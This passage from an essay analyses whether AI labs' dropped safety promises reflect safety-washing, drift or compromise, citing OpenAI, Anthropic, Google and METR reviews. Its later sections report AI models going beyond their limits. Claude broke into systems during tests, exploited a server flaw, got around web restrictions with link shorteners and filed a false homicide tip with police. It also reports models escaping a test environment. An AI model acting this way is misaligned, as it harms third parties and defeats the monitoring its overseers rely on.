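The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson thinks nearly the opposite, that talk in one direction makes action in that direction less likely. If a company sets up a council for gender equality, for example, everyone can relax because they believe somebody is dealing with the problem, and the company can put off acting on it. Christensen and colleagues accept that this happens. Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms have all declared their support for ending child slavery, yet child labour still keeps West African cocoa cheap. But Christensen and colleagues object that Brunsson looks at too short a period and so misses the cases where companies' conduct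 eventually catches up with their talk.

One of their examples is less encouraging than they make it sound. They cite Livesey and Graham's finding that Shell's talk of sustainable development drew the company into discussions with its critics and eventually changed its practices. But the Niger Delta was still polluted in 2011, fourteen years after Shell's pledge. The talk may have changed Shell's relations with its critics more than its subsidiary's handling of oil.

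Each theory could be true of some companies. According to Christensen and colleagues, what a company says changes how it acts only if employees, regulators or campaigners keep insisting that it do what it says. Christensen and colleagues suggest that outsiders tolerate a gap between words and actions for a while, provided the company documents its progress, including the steps that fail.

This advice sets no deadline, so a company can always say that it is still working towards its goal. Christensen and colleagues do not say how large a gap people should accept, or for how long. A pledge with a date avoids this problem, which is one reason BP's targets were much easier to judge than "Beyond Petroleum". Companies also often phrase aspirations as facts to inspire their staff. A company that says "We are the safest laboratory" rather than "We aim to be the safest laboratory" misleads people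 if the claim is untrue, even if it hopes the claim will do good.

### Evidence that outsiders can look for

A good first test is how a company treats its old safety claims. A company that has drifted may keep repeating its founding promise out of habit, but its leaders should be willing to correct it when told it is no longer true. A company that is deliberately safety-washing has a reason to keep the promise wherever customers and recruits will see it. Leaders who have compromised, or who disagree with their critics, have less need of the old wording because they think they can defend the new position.

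How a company announces a change also helps distinguish these cases. Strategic compromise is a decision, so the people who made it can announce it and say what the mission gets in return. Drift involves no single decision to announce, though leaders who notice it can explain it afterwards. Leaders who want to mislead would rather edit a page quietly, or explain the change without giving the main reason.

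A company's explanation of its conduct doesn't prove much by itself. Christensen and colleagues mention that the oil company Total defended working with Burma's military dictatorship by saying that its presence was needed to bring about change. That defense describes a strategic compromise, but the benefit is in the future, so nobody can check it yet. Such an explanation is more believable if the company says what improvement it expects and later reports whether it happened.

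People probably put too much weight on timing. A company that drops a promise just as keeping it becomes expensive can look as though it was never sincere, but sincere people also reconsider promises when they discover the cost, and companies drift because revenue is at stake. Timing is more useful for recognising sincere disagreement, since people who change their minds about safety should do so when they learn something about safety. Changing a promise before it comes due is fairer than breaking it, because everyone gets some warning, but it also allows a company to avoid ever breaking a promise by withdrawing each one in time.

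Private statements usually reveal more than anything a company publishes. If managers were safety-washing, they might discuss the public claim in private papers as a way to manage opinion. If they had drifted, the papers would probably show that people believed the claim, perhaps with growing unease. After a compromise, the private argument should look much like the public one. Outsiders seldom see such papers, though, and people in a large company believe different things.

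A final test is whether informed people with nothing to gain share the company's view. If the disagreement is sincere, some of them should. If only employees and shareholders do, it is more likely that financial interest explains their view. This evidence is hard to collect in AI because many of the people who understand the question work for a laboratory, own shares in one, or campaign against them.

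### Philip Morris, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

| Evidence | Philip Morris's youth programme | Google's weapons pledge | OpenAI's mission wording | Anthropic's RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old claim still in use | Yes, with the budget cited in court as proof of seriousness | No, list deleted | Safety gone from the tax return, still on the website | No, general pause promise removed |
| Announcement and reasons | No change to announce | Brief, through a blog post on democracies and AI | "Rephrased", with no reason for leaving out safety | Long and public |
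| Timing | Launched when lawsuits were already costly | After military AI became a serious market | After years of taking investors' money | Before the higher safety levels applied |
| Private statements | Success measured by favourable laws, in a 1991 paper | Little evidence | Plans for a for-profit arm in 2017, the year Altman praised the nonprofit form | More binding in some employees' accounts than in the text |
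| Informed outsiders | Against the company | Unclear on the pledge, critical of the 2026 contract | Ebrahim against the company | Divided |
| Best description | Washing | Open abandonment, perhaps compromise | Drift, then deliberate change | Strategic compromise |

Philip Morris is the easiest to classify, because its internal papers and its failure to find out whether fewer children smoked support the same conclusion.

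Google doesn't fit any of the four explanations well. It openly dropped a promise that had become inconvenient. Its argument about democracies might reflect a compromise or a sincere change of view about who should have military AI. But a company can also simply decide that a promise is no longer worth keeping, which is neither washing nor drift.

Ebrahim notes that OpenAI still says on its website that its mission requires progress on safety, which counts against the idea that it has stopped claiming to care. But he also cites a report by the technology outlet Platformer that OpenAI has disbanded its "mission alignment" team. The website is less reassuring if the company keeps its public language about safety while the people responsible for it lose their jobs or move elsewhere.

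Anthropic's change looks most like a strategic compromise, because the company made a decision and defended it. The board and Amodei approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in Time. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Quietly weakening the definitions would have looked more like safety-washing. But Anthropic's page of past versions offers a marked-up comparison with the previous text for several small revisions and not for version 3.0, where readers most needed one. The rewrite may have been too extensive for a useful comparison.

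Outsiders disagree about whether the compromise was good. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons, while Mowshowitz thinks the company broke a promise. One would expect a real dispute about safety to divide people this way, but that doesn't excuse how the company had described the old policy.

### When drift becomes washing

These explanations can apply to the same company at different times. OpenAI took its first outside investors in 2019, yet its tax filings for 2019 through 2023 described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This was barely defensible at first, because a nonprofit controlled the business and capped its profits. By 2023, when Microsoft was investing another $10 billion, it was very hard to defend. The shorter statement in the 2024 filing, which Ebrahim criticised for leaving out safety, also dropped this financial claim, which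 was no longer true.

Drift becomes safety-washing when a company continues to benefit from a promise it no longer keeps, even if it didn't plan to. The benefit might be a recruit who accepts less pay, a customer who chooses the company over a rival, or a regulator who leaves it alone. OpenAI probably gained little from the outdated sentence in its tax returns, because few people read tax returns when choosing a chatbot. The same sentence on a recruitment page would be more serious.

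Anthropic may have gone through a similar period. In May 2025 the company still described its policy as a public commitment, although according to Drake Thomas staff had been able to follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 for months. A company can discuss a change without having decided on it, and no company announces every idea it considers. But if Anthropic's leaders already expected to drop the promise while colleagues were citing it to recruits, the promise had become a form of safety-washing, even though the eventual announcement was candid. No public evidence establishes when the leaders decided.

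Compromise and sincere disagreement can occur together. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote a post about it titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One critic commented that Anthropic had broken a promise on which people based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, as his other projects had, and was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of who promised what to whom. A critic who said that other employees had repeatedly called the policy binding also said that Karnofsky's own statements had been consistent. So the private and public statements match for one of the most important people involved, but not for some of his colleagues.

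They also disagreed about politics. McInnis had blamed Anthropic for helping to create the political climate it complained of, but Karnofsky saw hardly any appetite for slowing AI down and feared that "overreaching" could be damaging. Both sides wanted stronger rules, so they disagreed at least partly about what would work. Seven months later, Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Either circumstances had changed a great deal, or the critics had been right that a company could say such things earlier.

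### An invented example: how much the evidence should count

Suppose an observer at first thinks drift and deliberate washing are equally likely explanations for a company's broken promise. The company then publishes a detailed account of its reasons.

How much open publication should change the observer's mind depends on how likely it is under each explanation. Suppose its chance is 0.6 if the company has drifted and 0.2 if it is safety-washing. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these two chances, which is 3. Even odds therefore become 3 to 1 in favour of drift, or a probability of 75%.

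Next the observer learns that the company dropped the promise just before keeping it would have become expensive. This timing would be likely under either explanation, even though it looks bad. If its probability is 0.7 under drift and 0.8 under washing, the ratio is 0.875, and the odds of drift fall only from 3 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, a probability of about 72%.

A sceptic who began at 1 to 4 against drift would finish at about 0.66 to 1, or 40%, after the same two pieces of evidence. Both observers have reasoned correctly and still disagree about which explanation is more likely. Much of the argument about AI companies may be of this kind, where people who already distrusted a laboratory and people who already admired it draw opposite conclusions from the same announcement.

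The result is also sensitive to the 0.2 chance that a safety-washing company publishes its reasons. That chance will rise if companies learn that openness earns them credit. If it rose to 0.5, publication would shift even odds only to 1.2 to 1.

An internal memo in which managers say that the promise was only ever for show could matter far more. If an observer would find such a memo in 1% of cases of drift and 30% of cases of washing, finding one would turn odds of 2.6 to 1 for drift into about 11 to 1 for washing.

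All these numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once we know which explanation is true, which is seldom the case with real evidence. A company that plans to drop a promise at a convenient moment may prepare a persuasive justification for the same day, in which case an observer should not count the timing and the justification as independent evidence. The example also leaves out strategic compromise, which would make open publication even more likely.

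### Responsibility without proof of motive

Sincere and insincere leaders often have the same reasons to appear thoughtful, cite competition and publish a plan. A financial interest doesn't distinguish them either. One commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that others were ignoring how rich Amodei would become from the stock market listing. His stake is a good reason to check his arguments carefully, but he would have it whether he was deceiving the public, deceiving himself or entirely right.

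A company may not have a single motive. Directors can vote unanimously for different reasons, and an employee may sincerely repeat a promise that a manager already regards as temporary.

For many purposes, motive can be left aside. In *Talk-action Dynamics*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021) draw on the philosopher John Searle's conditions for a proper promise, one of which is that the speaker sincerely intends to keep it. They drop this condition for organisations because a spokesperson's state of mind is hard to establish and doesn't determine whether the statement succeeds. They add that audiences may hear a promise in a vague statement with no explicit obligation, and that companies sometimes choose vague wording so that different audiences can each hear what they like.

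This theory of language does not settle who deserves blame, but it fits an ordinary moral judgement. Suppose a researcher accepts a lower salary because a laboratory says it will pause if its models become too dangerous. If the laboratory later withdraws the promise, she has lost the same thing whether its leaders lied or changed their minds, and the laboratory has benefited from her work either way. It seems reasonable to hold the laboratory responsible if it encouraged her belief, gained from it and had a chance to correct it. Outsiders can often establish these facts without knowing what anyone intended.

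In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) insists that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said so, but concedes that people could easily think it had bound itself and that the company is responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression, but they don't accuse it of bad faith. Franklin's reviewers reached the same judgment about The Body Shop in 1994.

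Motive still matters for deciding what to do next. If a laboratory has drifted, its supporters should worry about who funds it and who can overrule its managers. If it was safety-washing, they should discount whatever it promises now. If the disagreement is sincere, the two sides should argue about safety itself, which is harder after accusations of bad faith. A laboratory that says it compromised for the sake of its mission should be able to show how the compromise helped. Anthropic argued that it would lose the ability to do safety research if it fell behind, so it is fair to ask which of its findings a laboratory six months behind the frontier could not have made.

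## Whether founders' sincerity makes failures harder or easier to expose

Someone has to show publicly, with evidence, that a laboratory's conduct fell short of its claims before anyone can hold it responsible. Sincere founders could make this harder, because people look less closely at a company they trust. Sincere founders could also make it easier, because they may write down their promises and hire staff who care about those promises.

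Outsiders can't observe sincerity, so they respond to a company's reputation for it. A founder may have that reputation without deserving it, and a company can keep it after the people who earned it have left.

### Admirers and friends

The Body Shop had been trading for 18 years when Entine's article appeared. Libel law explains part of the delay, but some of the company's admirers admitted they should have checked its claims sooner.

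AI companies seem to get a much shorter grace period. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, published a list of Anthropic's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size weren't harshly criticised "basically every day".

A more serious problem is that few people know enough about frontier AI to check a laboratory's work, and many of them know each other. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the evaluation group METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they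 were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

These ties show that METR could be biased, but they don't show that it is. Its published conclusions about Anthropic have often been unflattering. But friendship may influence which questions people think to ask more than how they answer them, and that kind of bias would not show up in a published review.

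### Secrecy in the name of safety

An AI laboratory can plausibly say that it withholds details of its work because publishing them would help others build dangerous systems sooner, whereas a cigarette maker could hardly claim that it was hiding its research to protect smokers.

In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted evidence.

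Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be good, but they also protect its commercial lead, and a reader can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. Anthropic's leaders may not be able to tell either, if they believe the world is safer when their company is ahead.

Evidence of bad faith may also be missing because there was no bad faith. Philip Morris's planners wrote down what they wanted the public to think, and lawsuits later made those papers public. Sincere founders would leave no such papers. Critics who search and find nothing therefore have some evidence of sincerity, but it is weaker than the company's supporters may think. If, as in the earlier invented example, an observer would find a damning memo in 30% of cases of safety-washing and 1% of cases of drift, the observer would find none in 70% of washing cases and 99% of drift cases. Finding no memo would then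 move even odds only to about 1.4 to 1 in favour of drift.

### Moral licensing

Moral licensing, which List and Momeni blamed for shirking at a firm that promoted its good works, also appears in older experiments on prejudice. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), Monin and Miller found that participants given a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job, apparently because they had already shown that they weren't sexist.

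If founders react in the same way, years of sacrifice for a mission could make them less suspicious of their own decisions. However, the evidence for moral licensing is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015) and found a fairly small average effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies also found larger effects than unpublished ones, so journals may have been rejecting studies that found little or no effect. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, corrected for this with two methods, one of which reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to roughly zero.

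Most of these studies examined minor choices by individuals, but *License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) examined 49 large American firms. Firms with better records of social responsibility tended to behave less responsibly later, especially if their chief executives made a public show of being moral. Such firms sound a lot like mission-founded companies, but the sample was small and included no AI laboratories. Firms that do more good in public may also attract more scrutiny, in which case outsiders would simply have found more of their misconduct.

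Amodei's reply to Calvin resembles moral licensing in that it weighs good acts against bad ones. He wrote that what Anthropic had done for safety at commercial cost over the past year would "far outweigh" Calvin's list. His examples included its support for California's SB 53 and its strong safeguards against biological weapons. This is a fair answer to the question of what kind of company Anthropic is, but it doesn't excuse any particular item on the list. Amodei did concede that some items were mistakes.

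One item he conceded was a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to two faults in the models, which were prone to motivated reasoning and willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

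The mission can also serve as an excuse without moral licensing. Calvin's list includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Anyone who accepts this can justify almost anything that keeps the company ahead, such as a faster release or a larger data centre, on safety grounds. Philip Morris had no comparable argument for selling more cigarettes. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better too, though he stands by the Race to the Top.

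### Failures that Anthropic reported itself

Some companies publish their own failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, released on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access.

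Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description of a killer. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not mentioned forms.

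The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) shortened this to a complaint that the company took two months to report it, which is a little unfair. Anthropic took about 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September, and told the police nine or ten days later, on 7 October or, by its own account, 8 October, so most of the delay was due to poor monitoring.

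Without Anthropic's disclosure, the public would probably never have heard of Claude's false tip to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until the company called, and then found it in their records, marked as spam. During a test in May, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny, relaying The Verge. The contrast favours the laboratory founded on safety, though it rests on one episode at each company.

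Anthropic's August *Risk Report* also disclosed problems that outsiders could hardly have uncovered. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes one of them, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists others, including a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

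Anthropic began searching for security incidents in July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which the company found only while collecting transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A sincere company can still overlook its failures, and here the prospect of an outside review led it to search more thoroughly.

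Anthropic also decided how serious the October cases were, describing their real-world impact as "minimal". Bot Mutiny quoted Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight laboratory Transluce, who was encouraged that the company had volunteered the information but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

### METR's reviews

METR tried to provide some of that verification in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident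 that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's researchers had read an internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, the public version made the company look safer than it was. Calling this safety-washing is reasonable if the term doesn't require intent, although Anthropic weakened the charge by showing METR the missing examples and letting METR publish its conclusion.

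Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. A company acting in bad faith would probably have used the veto or refused METR access. xAI, for example, declined even to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Outsiders can therefore examine cooperative companies much more closely than secretive ones, and may find more faults in the cooperative ones as a result.

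In November METR published a second review, which looked at the risks of automated AI research and drew on much greater access. In this *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that models from mid-July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. METR could make this criticism because Anthropic had a written threshold. METR had also concluded, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company's February report did not adequately support its case that the risk was very low.

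Apparent contradictions also attract journalists. METR's study of research speed was technical and heavily redacted, but it made the news because it found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) set this finding against Amodei's appeals for restraint. The two aren't strictly inconsistent, since Amodei mainly wanted governments and companies to slow down together. But the same finding about a company that had never called for a slowdown would have been a much smaller story.

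### Deception without intent

Founders' sincerity matters less under American consumer law than it may to a journalist. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "deceptive" business practices. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. Most states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce.

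In 2014, the FTC accused the messaging company Snapchat of telling users that their messages would disappear forever, when recipients could easily save them in several ways. The company settled. The FTC did not have to show that Snapchat's founders knew the claim was false. If a company told parents that its chatbot was safe for children and it was not, the company's sincere belief would be a similarly weak defence.

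Many of the statements that critics of AI companies care about would be harder to challenge, though. Courts dismiss vague boasts as "puffery" because reasonable people don't rely on them. The Body Shop's promise to be "the most honest cosmetics company in the world" would probably count as puffery, and a promise to benefit all of humanity might too.

Promises about the future are also hard to challenge under consumer law. If Anthropic meant its 2023 promise to pause and withdrew it before having to act on it, it is hard to identify a false statement. A lawyer would have a better case if the company had kept advertising the promise after deciding to drop it. The lawyer might also struggle to show that the promise was material, because few customers choose a chatbot based on its developer's policy on pausing. Recruits relied on the promise most, but consumer law does not protect people as employees.

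Motive can matter when the FTC seeks money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of getting refunds for consumers. When a company has not broken a more specific rule, the main remaining option requires the FTC to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Honesty therefore gives founders some protection from having to pay, though the FTC can still obtain an order to stop the conduct.

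Investors have separate protections, which matter for Anthropic because it has filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public. A company is generally liable for a materially false statement of fact in the document it files for such a sale, even if the mistake was innocent. Sincerity matters more when the statement is an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not false just because it proves wrong, though it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for the opinion. A laboratory that says it *believes* its models are safe is therefore better protected than one that says it tests every model before release, if both statements prove wrong.

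### The state suits and the FTC's inquiries

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

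Safety claims are therefore central to these suits, but they are claims about a product that families use, so the states don't need to show that OpenAI abandoned its founding mission or that Altman never believed in it. OpenAI's reply is also about the product. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Those protections are relevant if they work, but an improvement made after the harm would not make an earlier claim true.

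The FTC's inquiries are at an earlier stage. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic responded that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

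The FTC's subpoenas are not accusations, and the agency has not said which claims, if any, it considers deceptive. The documents it requested would let it compare the companies' public assurances with what they knew about their safeguards and incidents. It could also bring a case without relying on any safety claim, because the law separately bans "unfair" practices that cause consumers substantial harm. The inquiries may still bear on sincerity, because investigators can demand private documents, as litigants did in the tobacco cases, and could find evidence of bad faith even though a deception case doesn't require it.

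Investigations like these may discourage candour, because a company that volunteers its failures gives regulators and plaintiffs a list of things to ask about. So far this has not silenced Anthropic, which published its October report while the FTC was already investigating.

### Proving a broken promise, proving bad faith and changing conduct

Exposing a company can mean showing that it broke a promise or made a misleading claim, or showing that its leaders acted in bad faith. Neither necessarily makes the company behave better.

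| Case | Broken promise or misleading claim | Bad faith | Main cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | Proof only after decades | Proof in internal papers | Lawsuits |
| The Body Shop | Partial proof from Entine, later support from the company's own reviewer | No proof | Bad publicity |
| Ben & Jerry's, Rainforest Crunch | Misleading packaging, questioned by a reviewer the company had hired | No proof | Founders' own decision |
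| OpenAI's restructuring | Dispute over the mission, with no verdict on it | No proof | Attorneys general |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Company's own announcement of its withdrawal | No proof | No return to the promise |

Sincerity seems to make a broken promise somewhat easier to prove. Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic gave outsiders access that Philip Morris would never have allowed. A company that expects to keep its word also has less reason to be vague, and critics could check the 2023 RSP against later versions because it was specific. But an insincere company can make a specific promise too. The Frank Statement was public, dated and fairly detailed, yet for decades it did little to expose the companies that signed it, because they controlled most of the evidence about what they knew. Access to evidence probably matters more than the sincerity of the promise.

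A reputation for sincerity makes it harder to prove that founders acted in bad faith, though if they are sincere, there is no bad faith to expose. The reputation does harm when founders don't deserve it, or when critics spend so long trying to prove a lie that they neglect a broken promise they could easily document. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal and questioned him about it in court, but the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

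Sincerity has a mixed effect on conduct. Sincere leaders may correct a fault once they accept it exists, as the founders of Ben & Jerry's did with their packaging. After finding the false police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. But leaders who are sure of their purpose can be slow to accept that they are at fault. The Body Shop first responded to Entine by accusing him of vilification, and Anthropic still defends dropping its promise to pause.

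Outside pressure works on sincere and insincere companies alike. A judge made Philip Morris publish corrections regardless of whether its managers cared about smokers. OpenAI's leaders may have believed that their December 2024 plan served the mission, but two attorneys general had the power to object, and the company left its nonprofit in control.
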